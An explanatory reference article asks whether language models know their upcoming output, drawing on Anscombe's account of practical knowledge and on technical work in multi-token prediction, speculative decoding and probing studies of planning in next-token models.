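# Multi-token prediction, diffusion language models and whether a model can know what it is about to say

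## What would it be for a language model to know what it is about to say?

A speaker who is interrupted mid-sentence and asked what they are saying can normally answer at once, without having listened to their own voice. It is an open question whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could know what it is saying in a similar way, or only by reading what it has already written.

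Most language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers train them to predict the next one. Two newer designs work differently. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. A diffusion language model works on a whole passage together, filling in many positions, and in some designs revising them, before the text is final. Both kinds of model have something like a draft of words they have not yet produced. Whether having a draft amounts to knowing what one is about to say depends on what that knowledge is in people. Much of the modern discussion of such knowledge goes back to *Intention* (1957), a book by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

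In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) writes that he can predict a dinner companion's views on a topic in ethics from past conversations and drafts he has read, but can give his own view "without having to read my drafts or listen to myself conversing". The same contrast holds for human actions. In an example from *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge* (Lam, 2023), Ellie climbs a tree to save a cat while a crowd looks on. Everyone present knows that she is saving the cat, but only the onlookers know it from watching her.

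### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model generates them in order, each one depending on all the tokens before it. Given the text "The cat sat on the", the network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers, in which every position can draw on the positions before it. A final component, the prediction head, converts the resulting internal state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It might give 0.5 to "mat", 0.2 to "sofa" and much smaller probabilities to many thousands of others. A sampling procedure outside the network then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The system adds that token to the text and runs the network again.

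In symbols, the model assigns a text of T tokens the probability

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Training by next-token prediction raises these factors on existing text. It never directly scores the network on a token further ahead.

In this design, a sampled token returns to the network as input, in the same form as words that a user typed. It therefore looks as though the model, like any reader, learns what it has said from the transcript of tokens it has already emitted and can only guess at the rest. The random draw strengthens this worry, because the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.5 and "sofa" 0.2, but something outside the network chose between them. The network has no trace of the result until it reads the chosen token on the next pass.

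A language model usually keeps the internal states from earlier positions in memory, and its computation at later positions uses those states as well as the words. In a standard model, the states depend only on the text and the network's fixed weights, so a fresh copy of the model would compute the same states from the same text, even if somebody else had written it.

Still, reading the transcript cannot fully explain whatever the network's states carry about the end of a sentence while it is writing the beginning, because the end is not there to read yet. The network may be forecasting the end from the beginning, as a sceptic will say, but an onlooker can do that too. The speaker in the opening example seems to have something better than a good forecast.

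### Knowledge without observation

Anscombe introduces the idea of knowledge without observation with an example about the body. People usually know whether their knee is bent without looking at it or relying on a special sensation, such as a tingle, as a sign. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, traces the example to the late notebooks of her teacher, Ludwig Wittgenstein. Anscombe uses "observation" for cases where "separately describable sensations" give a person their basis for saying something. She still calls the knee case knowledge, and not just an ability to say the right thing, because a person can get it wrong. She doesn't speak of knowing where one feels a pain, because she believes there is no difference in that case between knowing and merely thinking that one knows.

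The knee example is contestable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the body's sense of its own position surely plays some part in informing us, and that it is unclear why this should not count as inner observation. But little depends on this example. Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’*, argues that such examples are poorly suited to explaining Anscombe's main concern, the knowledge people have of what they are intentionally doing.

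That knowledge is of an action under a description. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. The pump fills the water tank of a house, and because someone has poisoned the water, he is poisoning the people who live there, as he intends. These are several descriptions of one action, and he can give each of them in answer to the question "Why are you doing that?" His movements also cast a shadow on a rockery, creating what looks like a face from one spot. If he knows about the shadow, he knows because he happened to see it. Newstead (2009) explains in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* that if a person replies to "Why are you sawing that plank?" with "I didn't know I was", they were not sawing that plank intentionally.

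Newstead points out that agents often know their actions only under broad descriptions. Someone raising an arm knows that they are raising it, but not which muscles are contracting. Speech is similar. A woman turning down an invitation knows that she is turning it down, but may have no idea that her sentence has nineteen syllables. So a person can know what they are about to say without having every word ready, and it would be unfair to ask more of a machine. For a language model, the exact tokens, the gist of an answer and the kind of answer (a refusal, say) are separate things to know, and a model might know one without knowing the others.

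### Practical knowledge

Anscombe also claims that an agent's knowledge of an intentional action is practical knowledge, "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge is "derived from the objects known" and has to fit them. Schwenkler, in *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’*, thinks this claim matters more to her argument than the claim about observation. Anscombe imagines a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving any reports about it. He knows what his workers are building because he decides it.

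Schwenkler and Newstead both read Anscombe's "cause" as what Aristotle called a formal cause, meaning whatever makes some material into one thing of a definite kind. She does not mean that a thought occurs first and then sets the body in motion. Without the man's understanding of what he is doing, there would be arm movements and flowing water, but nothing would make the movements a means to the flow.

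Schwenkler argues that this can't be enough by itself, using an image from Wittgenstein. Leaves are blowing about in the wind and thinking, "Now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way." Their thoughts always match their movements, but the wind alone moves the leaves, and they would travel the same paths if they thought nothing. To know one's movements as an agent, one has to guide them by thinking.

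The model must also have this knowledge before it produces the words. Newstead describes a teacher who has planned what to write on the board and so knows what she is going to write before she starts. This knowledge could not come from muscle feedback, which begins only once she moves and takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain. Newstead grants that a critic could cite Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of conscious decisions and call the teacher's impression a myth. She replies that the exact timing of a movement doesn't matter, because the teacher's advance knowledge is of what she is going to write, which is broader and more conceptual.

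*The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge* (Li, 2026) explains why practical knowledge is puzzling. It is supposed to bring about its object without relying on observation, yet also to cover events in the world, such as a wall turning yellow under the brush. It is hard to see how the painter could know that the wall is turning yellow without looking. Anscombe rejected the view that the painter has practical knowledge only of their intention and learns the rest by looking. She called it "a mad account" because it leaves only luck to connect what a person does with what happens.

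### Two rival readings

Schwenkler keeps the idea of practical knowledge but gives up the claim that it must always be independent of perception. In his version of the pump story, the man has heard that the pipe often breaks, and he has a device that shows how much poison has reached the tank. He watches the reading climb as he pumps, and that is how he knows he is poisoning the supply. His knowledge still has a practical role, since he would stop and put something right if the reading stayed flat.

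Anscombe would say that the man has practical knowledge of what he is doing and separate, "speculative" knowledge, from the senses, of what is happening to the water. Schwenkler replies that the two can't be separated, because the man is filling the tank only if water is getting through, so he can't know that he is filling it without knowing that water is getting through. On this view, knowledge is practical if the agent uses it to steer the action, whatever its source.

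The argument is most convincing for effects at some distance from the agent. Speakers may have to watch a listener's face to know whether they are persuading anyone, but they seldom need to check which words they are saying. A language model differs because its unreliable step, sampling, comes immediately before the output. Even if the network's states strongly favoured "mat", the sampler could still produce "sofa", and only the transcript would show it. If Schwenkler is right, having to check the transcript would not by itself rule out practical knowledge.

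The other rival is more deflationary. Sarah Paul holds that people infer what they are doing from knowing what they intend. Piñeros Glasscock (2020), in *Alienation or Regress*, sets out her view in order to attack it. People have privileged access to their intentions, meaning a way of knowing them that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks, and from there they reason as follows:

1. I intend to take a walk after lunch.
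2. If I intend to take a walk after lunch, I will take one.
3. So I will take a walk after lunch.

The reasoning can be fast and unconscious, which would explain why the conclusion feels immediate.

Piñeros Glasscock objects to the second step, which differs from "If the fire is burning, the room will warm up." The fire will warm the room unless somebody interferes, but the walk will happen only if the walker takes it. If I rely on my own follow-through as I rely on the fire, as a regularity I have come to expect, I treat as settled something that is up to me. I then know my future only as an addict does when she predicts that she will smoke today. He calls this alienated knowledge. If I instead accept the second step because I believe that I will carry out my intention, that belief is already about my future action. On Paul's view it therefore needs its own inference, and that inference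 needs another.

His example of the alienated kind is a woman named Moria, who forgets her plans and so writes each one in a diary as soon as she forms it. She always does what she has written. To find out what she is doing today, she looks in the diary, reflects that she generally does what she finds there, and concludes that she is going to the gym. She is right and has excellent grounds, but she has learned it as a spectator would, and this would still be true if she read each entry a few milliseconds after writing it.

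Moria is about the closest human case to the transcript-reading worry, since a model that works out its next words from a plan in its own transcript seems much like her. Piñeros Glasscock accepts that ordinary people can check their calendars and still know as agents what they are going to do. Moria's mistake, on this account, is to ignore that what she will do depends on what she thinks about it now. A defender of Paul could deny that all knowledge of one's actions has to pass this test. Paul's view also has one clear advantage when applied to machines, because researchers could investigate separately whether a model has access to an internal state that works like an intention and how reliably that state leads to matching output.

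### Explicit and implicit representations

Millgram stresses that Anscombe did not think of an intention as an extra item that someone could attach to an action from outside. But if anything guides a network's writing, it must be some state of the network, so it matters how those states represent upcoming words.

An explicit representation of upcoming output is a state that has been trained to represent specific future tokens and that people can read as tokens without building another tool. Suppose a model has an extra prediction head for the token after next. Given "The cat sat on the", that head produces probabilities for the token that will follow the next word, which could be "mat" or "sofa", and its top prediction might be a full stop. Every autoregressive model explicitly represents the very next token, so the more interesting cases are representations of later tokens.

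An implicit representation carries information about later words without having been trained to represent them. A model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet might select the rhyme word early and generate the rest of the line to lead up to it. Next-token prediction can encourage this indirectly, because later positions draw on the network's earlier internal states, and a state that prepares for the rhyme makes the final word easier to predict. To find such a state, researchers typically use a probe, a small separate model trained to predict the later word from the network's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and a powerful enough probe might be computing the rhyme itself.

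An explicit representation is not necessarily better for self-knowledge than an implicit one. Engineers can read it easily, but the output of an extra head might influence nothing else in the model, while an implicit state steers the entire line.

### Four working conditions

The four conditions below are original to this reference. They draw on Anscombe and on introspection research, which tests whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states. They do not settle whether a language model has beliefs or experiences.

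1. The model represents its output before emitting it.
2. That representation helps bring the output about, and a mismatch between the two counts against the output.
3. The model's access to the representation does not come from reading its own output.
4. The model can use the representation in report and reasoning.

Every autoregressive model represents its output at least one token ahead, so the condition that a model represent its output in advance is demanding only over longer distances. Whether a model meets it may also depend on whether it must represent the exact words or only the gist. Newstead's teacher would meet the condition for the sentence on the board, but probably not for each stroke of the chalk.

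The requirement that the representation help cause the output comes from the example of the wind-blown leaves. Researchers can test for this in a network by altering the representation and seeing whether the words change. If they don't, the representation played no part in producing them. The requirement about mismatches comes from Anscombe's remark on a person who says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. She says the mistake is one "of performance", just as a shopper who comes home without the butter has not shown that the shopping list was wrong. When a forecast doesn't match the event, however, the mistake is in the forecast. An autoregressive model cannot take back a token, but it can correct itself in the words that follow or continue from the token without correcting it.

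Condition 3 is weaker than some philosophers would require. Lam observes that people say they notice themselves tapping a foot or feeling disoriented, but not that they notice what they are intentionally doing. He therefore counts every kind of noticing as observation, including introspection. By that standard, a model that detected its own plans through an inner monitor would only be observing itself, even if it never read its transcript. Such a model would satisfy condition 3, which excludes only knowledge the model gets by reading its transcript. Researchers can test for this by keeping the text fixed, changing the internal state, and checking whether the model's account of what it is about to write also changes.

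Report and reasoning matter because a state can shape behaviour without being available for anything else. English speakers say "big red ball" and not "red big ball", but most of them could not give the rule. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, and Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire it, in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. A plan for the end of a sentence might also be tacit. The model would write towards its rhyme word every time, but if a user asked how the line would end, it might answer by guessing from the words so far, as a different model could.

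## How does a model predict several future tokens at once?

Multi-token prediction gives a network explicit representations of later words through a change in training. Under ordinary next-token prediction, developers adjust the network's weights to reduce a single number, the loss:

L_1 = −Σ_t log P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t in a training text, P is the probability that the network assigns, and Σ_t adds up the terms for all positions. Because of the logarithm, the loss rises steeply as the probability given to the actual token approaches zero. If the text continues with "mat", a probability of 0.5 for "mat" adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61.

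At Meta, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, scored the network on the next n tokens at every position:

L_n = −Σ_t log P(x_{t+1}, …, x_{t+n} | x_1, …, x_t)

When n is 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. When n is 4 and the text is "The cat sat on the mat", the network must predict "sat", "on", "the" and "mat" from "The cat" alone.

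### Parallel heads

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^18 possible four-token sequences, too many for a network to give each one its own probability. Gloeckle and colleagues avoid this by predicting each position separately. Their network has a shared trunk that processes the text and n prediction heads on top.

1. The trunk reads the tokens up to position t and produces an internal state, z_t.
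2. Each head, which is one further layer of the network, processes z_t in its own way.
3. A final matrix, the same for all the heads, turns each result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax rescales the scores into probabilities.
4. During training, head 1 has to match the next token in the text, head 2 the token after that, and so on.

The loss is then a sum over the heads, where P_i is the probability from head i:

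L_n = −Σ_t Σ_{i=1}^{n} log P_i(x_{t+i} | z_t)

Training passes the errors from all the heads back into the trunk and adjusts its weights too, which pushes z_t towards carrying information about all n tokens. Storing every head's scores for the whole vocabulary at once would take a lot of memory, so the system processes the heads one at a time and adds up their corrections at the trunk. The researchers removed one layer from the trunk for every layer they added in a head, so the extra heads don't give the network an unfair advantage in size.

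### How two correct heads produce "New Angeles"

Predicting each position separately has a cost. Suppose that after "She flew to", half of the training texts continue with "New York" and half with "Los Angeles", and that each word is one token. The best possible first head gives 0.5 to "New" and 0.5 to "Los". The best possible second head gives 0.5 to "York" and 0.5 to "Angeles". If a system draws one word from each head independently, it multiplies the probabilities:

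| Pair | Share of the texts | Probability from two separate heads |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Half the time, the result is a city that doesn't exist. More training can't fix this, because each head's loss is lowest when it matches the frequencies at its own position, and both heads already do. Their combined loss on these two words is 1.39, whereas a model that predicts the pair jointly could reach 0.69.

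Taking the most probable word from each head can make things worse. Suppose the texts continue with "New York" 40% of the time, "Los Angeles" 30%, and "Port Angeles", a city in Washington State, 30%. The first head's most probable word is "New", at 40%, and the second head's is "Angeles", at 60%. Each head is right about its own position, but together they produce "New Angeles" every time. *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms* (2025) gives a similar example from poker, in which "high card" and "full house" combine into "high house".

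Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) argue in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* that separate heads also let the trunk retain less information. Their example is a text of seven zeros and ones. The first four digits are random. If the fourth is 1, the last three repeat the first three, and if it is 0, the last three are the first three with every digit flipped. After 1, 0, 1, the text is therefore equally likely to continue with 1, 1, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 1, 0. But each of those four positions, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Four separate heads can reach their lowest possible loss by giving 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, even if the trunk has kept no information about the first three digits. Sampling independently from those heads would produce a valid ending one time in eight.

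A person about to say "New York" or "Los Angeles" normally has a whole name ready. The separate heads predict "New" or "Los" for the first word and "York" or "Angeles" for the second, but their output contains no information about which first word goes with which second word.

### Sequential modules

One remedy is to feed each head the tokens that the earlier heads have proposed. *Medusa* (2024) and *Hydra* (2024) both add heads to an existing language model. Each Medusa head uses only the trunk's state, while each Hydra head also receives the earlier heads' proposals. If the first Hydra head proposes "New", the second can give nearly all its probability to "York". In the notation of *EntMTP* (2026), a Medusa head computes p(x_{t+i} | z_t), and a Hydra head computes p(x_{t+i} | x_1, …, x_t, x̂_{t+1}, …, x̂_{t+i−1}), where the hats mark proposed tokens.

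The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very large model using a sequential design, which adds an extra module.

1. The trunk reads the text up to position t and produces a state, from which the main head predicts x_{t+1}.
2. The module joins this state to the embedding of x_{t+1}, the list of numbers that stands for that token. A matrix shrinks the pair to the size of a single state.
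3. One more transformer layer processes the result and can draw on earlier positions as it does so.
4. The main model's own head turns the output into probabilities for x_{t+2}.

A second module would take the first module's state, join it to the embedding of x_{t+2}, and predict x_{t+3}. The total loss is

L = L_1 + (λ / D) × (L^1 + … + L^D)

where D is the number of modules, L^k is the average loss of module k, and λ sets how much the extra predictions count. DeepSeek used a single module, with λ at 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

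During training, the x_{t+1} that goes into the module comes from the text, but during generation it is the token the model has just chosen. The module therefore predicts less far ahead than it may seem to, because the model has already chosen "New" by the time the module predicts "York". In the Meta design, the second head predicts its word before the model has chosen the first one.

Ahn and colleagues criticize the DeepSeek design for a different reason. Its modules process the whole earlier text again with an additional layer, so they can compute information that the trunk did not. An accurate module is therefore weak evidence that the trunk's own state already contained the later word.

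### What later designs change

Their alternative, joint multi-token prediction, also supplies the intermediate tokens, but to a small attention layer that receives only those tokens and one trunk state. In the seven-digit example, this layer gets the fourth digit during training but not the first three, so it can predict the ending only if the trunk's state has kept them. Ahn and colleagues present this as preliminary work. In a small text model with 162 million parameters (the adjustable weights), predicting one extra token raised the next-token loss slightly, from 3.062 to 3.100.

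*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2025) replaces extra heads with special "register" tokens, inserted between the ordinary tokens of a training text. A register placed after x_t is trained to predict x_{t+d}, where the training program picks the distance d at random for each text. The register's position label indicates how far ahead to predict. Registers can draw on the ordinary tokens before them, but ordinary tokens can't draw on registers, so removing the registers after training doesn't change the model's computation on ordinary tokens.

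Several 2026 papers deal with the gap between training, where heads see correct text, and use, where they see text that the model produced. *AngelSpec* (2026) describes the problem in Hy3, a language model trained with one MTP layer. To draft several tokens, the system has to run this layer repeatedly on its own output, which it never did in training. Errors build up, and the main model accepts the second and third drafted tokens much less often than the first. *AngelSpec* fixes this by running the layer several times in a row during training, each time on its previous result. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, instead hide random parts of the earlier text from parallel heads during half of the scoring, so that the heads learn to cope with a damaged context.

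*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) trains the MTP heads to match the main head's later prediction instead of the text itself. Suppose the next word in the text is "mat". An MTP head predicting from two positions back gives it a probability of 0.3, and the main head later gives it 0.5. Standard training pushes the MTP head's prediction up by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Teoh splits this into 0.2, which would bring the MTP head level with the main head, and a remaining 0.5. In models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the remainder made up about 80% of the training signal that reached the trunk from the MTP heads, and it was at least four times noisier than the rest. Teoh's method removes the remainder from the updates to the heads and trunk.

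The head then learns to predict the model's own later prediction, rather than the token that appears in the text, as in standard training. This seems closer to self-knowledge, although during training the model makes that later prediction after reading the real intervening words, not words it generated. The practical gain was modest. At the largest size, the main model accepted 1.64–1.70 of every three drafted tokens, depending on the kind of text, up from 1.60–1.67.

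*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller head, trained to predict the internal states that the trunk will have a few positions later. The head adds at most 1% to the number of parameters, partly because it doesn't have to score the whole vocabulary. For the same reason, its output doesn't explicitly represent upcoming words.

### Drafting and checking

Developers who keep the MTP heads after training usually do so for speed. A large model generates slowly mainly because the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every pass. It fetches them only once per pass, whether the pass handles one token or five. A model can also score many positions at once, as it does in training, if the tokens at those positions are already given. Speculative decoding supplies those tokens as a draft. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan,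 Kalman and Matias, 2022) used a small separate model to write the draft, and MTP heads can do this instead. Each round has four steps.

1. The drafter proposes γ tokens.
2. The main model reads the text and the whole draft in one pass. It computes its own probabilities for each drafted position and for the position after the draft.
3. The system goes through the draft from left to right. It accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the main model's probability for the token and q is the drafter's.
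4. At the first rejection, the system throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the main model's probabilities.

For the replacement, the system subtracts q from p for every word, sets negative results to zero, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Imagine a vocabulary of three words to continue "The cat sat on the". The main model gives "mat" 0.5, "sofa" 0.2 and "rug" 0.3, while the drafter overrates "sofa":

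| Word | Main model, p | Drafter, q | Accepted from the draft | Added by replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| rug | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The system always accepts "mat" and "rug", because the main model assigns them higher probabilities than the drafter does. It accepts "sofa" with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Since the drafter proposes "sofa" half the time, the system outputs it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and rejects it with probability 0.3. The differences p − q are 0.1 for "mat" and 0.2 for "rug", so a replacement is "mat" one time in three and "rug" two times in three. Counting both accepted and replacement tokens, the system outputs each word with exactly the probability the main model assigns it.

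The output probabilities would match the main model's for any numbers. If the main model gives a word probability p and the draft model gives it q, the word reaches the output through the draft with probability min(p, q) and through replacement with probability max(0, p − q). These add up to p. The replacement probabilities are correct because the values of max(0, p − q), added over all the words, equal the chance of a rejection. The same argument applies at the next position, so the output follows the main model's distribution exactly, as *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states. Engineers call such a method lossless. A given run may differ from a run without drafting, as any two random runs may, but every possible text keeps the same probability.

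The draft's quality affects the speed but not the output distribution. Leviathan and colleagues tried a drafter that simply used a table of word pairs to look up which word most often follows the previous one. On translation from English to German, they estimated that the main model would accept about a fifth of its proposals, enough to run 1.25 times as fast.

In the three-word example, the acceptance rate α is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. If every drafted token had the same independent chance of acceptance, the average number of tokens per round would be

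(1 − α^{γ+1}) / (1 − α)

which is 2.53 for a draft of three tokens. Drafting takes time as well. If each drafting step takes 5% as long as a pass of the main model, the speed gain falls to 2.53 / 1.15, or about 2.2. A poor drafter or a slow one can cancel the gain, and *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) accordingly treats the formula as a balance between acceptance and cost that guarantees no fixed speed-up.

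### Looser rules for accepting a draft

Some systems accept more tokens by giving up the guarantee. *Medusa* replaces the test above with "typical acceptance", which takes the main model's most probable token first and then accepts further drafted tokens if the main model gives them a high enough probability. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) describes this test as a fixed minimum probability combined with a threshold that depends on how uncertain the main model is. Jiang and colleagues accept a token if it is among the main model's K most probable. The text stays the same if K = 1 and the main model would always have picked its most probable token anyway, but a larger K can change it.

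Suppose the system in the three-word example uses a loose rule that accepts any drafted word to which the main model assigns a probability of at least 0.1. All three words pass, so the output follows the drafter's probabilities, and "sofa" appears 50% of the time, although the main model would have written it only 20% of the time.

*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) leaves the main head out of the test. Its models predict bytes, which are smaller than most tokens, and the system accepts a byte if the drafting head gives it a probability of at least 0.9. Separate parallel heads passed this test for 58% to 65% of their bytes, depending on the task. Another design, with a single drafting head, passed it for only 46% to 52% but produced better results at similar speeds. The researchers attribute this to the independence of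 the parallel heads, which they say were confident and often wrong. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the single head also predicts the bytes of a segment without seeing which other bytes the system will pick for it. This kind of acceptance rate measures the drafting head's confidence, not its agreement with the main model.

### Does anything return to the trunk?

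Developers can remove the extra heads after training, and the main model works normally without them. The Meta and DeepSeek designs both allow this, and *LightMTP* and the register method are meant for it. A model trained with multi-token prediction may therefore contain no explicit representation of any token beyond the next one by the time people use it.

If the heads are kept, they use the trunk's internal states, but the trunk doesn't use theirs. When the heads propose "New York", the trunk receives only those tokens, which the main model has to read to check the draft. The system discards whatever the trunk computed from rejected tokens, while accepted tokens become part of the transcript like any others. If the checking is lossless, removing the heads would leave the probability of every text unchanged, which will matter for whether the heads' predictions could count as intentions.

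The heads influence the trunk only during training, and only if developers train the two together. *Medusa* has one version that does this and another that freezes the trunk, so that the heads can use only the information its states already contain. Gloeckle and colleagues report that heads are much more accurate when multi-token prediction is part of the original training than when developers add it to a finished next-token model. This suggests that joint training puts more information about later words into the trunk, although the heads also get far more training.

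### Multi-token prediction in the models of 2026

Multi-token prediction (MTP) is now common in large models whose developers publish their designs. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained with it, and cites recent models from Xiaomi and MiniMax. Most use sequential modules like those of DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia gave Nemotron 3 Ultra an extra phase of training to bring the MTP heads' predictions closer to the main head's.

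Google has published detailed measurements for its Gemma 4 family. The drafter that Galgani, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient and Robust Drafting with Multi-Token Prediction* is a stack of four small layers attached to the end of the main model. It starts from the trunk's final state and the token that the system has just chosen, and proposes a token. It then runs again on its own last state and the token it proposed. At each step, it can also consult the states that the trunk has stored for the earlier text, but it adds nothing to that store. Google trained it to look three tokens ahead, and it turned out to be useful for drafts of up to nine. These are the results on data-centre chips, with the length of draft that worked best for each model:

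| Gemma 4 model | Tokens drafted per round | Average tokens gained per round | Speed compared with no drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4 | 2.71 | 1.97× |
| E4B | 9 | 3.45 | 2.33× |
| 12B | 6 | 3.69 | 2.67× |
| 26B, mixture of experts | 4 | 3.27 | 1.34× |
| 31B | 8 | 4.26 | 3.14× |

The 26B model gains least because it activates only some of its parts, called "experts", for each token. Different drafted tokens may need different experts, so checking several at once means fetching more weights. On a Google Pixel 11 phone, the two smallest models ran about 1.9 and 2 times as fast, with median acceptance rates of 0.48 and 0.50.

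Galgani and colleagues also compared drafters for the 31B model, using drafts of eight tokens. DFlash, which drafts all the tokens in parallel, gained 3.15 tokens per round, against 4.26 for Google's sequential drafter. This is consistent with parallel drafts suffering from mismatched words. But EAGLE-3, from a line of drafters that also work one token at a time, gained only 2.80, so the order of drafting can't be the whole explanation.

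Published figures for different models are hard to compare. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3, which drafted only one token per round, ran 1.8 times as fast, with the main model accepting 85% to 90% of drafted tokens. Meta's parallel heads made generation 3.0 times as fast on computer code, with 2.5 of every 3 drafted tokens accepted, and 2.7 times as fast on ordinary text. Google's average number of tokens per round includes the one that the main model supplies itself, but Teoh's count leaves it out. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) points out that the average number of accepted tokens also depends on the acceptance rule.

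A drafter can also become less accurate if developers fine-tune the main model for a special task, such as writing database queries, without retraining the drafter, because its proposals can still reflect how the model used to write. Google addresses this by retraining the drafter to match the altered model. In the best case, this cut the number of passes the main model needed by a factor of 1.83, compared with fine-tuning the main model alone.

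## Does training on several future tokens change how a model plans?

If developers remove the extra prediction heads after training, multi-token prediction can affect what a model writes only through the changes it made to the rest of the network. Researchers look for those changes by training pairs of models that differ only in their training objective. Models trained only to predict the next token already carry information about later ones, so the baseline for this comparison is fairly high.

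### What next-token models carry about later words

An early demonstration, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-J, a next-token model with six billion parameters. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". The researchers copied the internal state at "in" into a run of the same model on an unrelated prompt, supplied "New", and checked whether the model would predict "York". With a specially trained prompt, this recovered the original next word more than 48% of the time, against 20.1% for a table that used only the preceding word. The researchers tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text.

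Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, considered two explanations for why such information is there. A network might compute something that doesn't help with the next word because it will help later, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help with the next word might happen to help later too, which they call breadcrumbs. To test this, they trained "myopic" models without the corrections that each position normally gets from the losses at later positions. On an artificial number task that rewarded early preparation, ordinary models computed the values they would need in advance, while myopic models did little or no better than always answering zero. On natural text, small models such as GPT-2 seemed to rely mostly on breadcrumbs, but pre-caching mattered more in larger models, such as Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters.

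Other researchers have looked for plans that cover a whole response or paragraph. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained simple probes on models' states at the prompt. The probes could predict the length of the response, a character choice in a story, and the final answer to a multiple-choice question. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) decoded text from a small Llama model's state at a paragraph break. This text resembled the real next paragraph about as closely as text written by a model that had seen that paragraph's first five tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, very little about the next paragraph's topic was detectable before the break.

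In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a Claude model had candidate rhyme words active before it began a line of a poem, and that altering them changed the line. Pochinkov and colleagues count this work among the strongest evidence of planning. It is a real case of the implicit plan for a couplet imagined earlier, and it is stronger evidence than a successful probe because the researchers intervened on the plan.

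How far ahead the information reaches depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a model's states on the prompt were related to the states from which it later chose each token. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the relation fell to about a fifth of its initial strength by the tenth token after the first. When the model had to find a path through a graph, the relation was stronger for the second unknown node than for the first.

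In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) used this latent information to draft later tokens. In their example, they added meaningless placeholder tokens to the question "what is two plus two?" and found the right later tokens among an ordinary model's 200 highest-scoring candidates. After light training with special mask tokens, the right tokens were in the top ten. With a small added module to make the drafted tokens fit together, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote code and mathematics nearly five times as fast, and its ordinary next-token predictions did not change. A model can therefore have information about later words without multi-token training, although such training might change how much information it has and how it uses it.

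### A choice that depends on the end

The clearest evidence that training on several future tokens changes how a model plans comes from a puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). A star graph has several arms leading out from one start node. The model reads a shuffled list of the edges, a start and a goal, and has to write the path between them. Take the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, with 3 as the start and 0 as the goal. Two edges leave node 3, and only the one to 6 leads to 0. The easy way to find this out is to work backward from 0. Once the model has written 6, it only has to follow the one edge that leaves it.

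Next-token training handles this badly because of teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the network the correct text up to each position, regardless of what it would have written. On a longer arm, the network is given the correct second node when it has to predict the third, so it only needs to look up the edge that leaves the second. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to calculate but was picking up hints from people nearby. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), the shortcut leaves useful supervision from only one token, the first node of the arm. On a five-node path, the network learns nothing about choosing an arm from three of the four nodes after the start.

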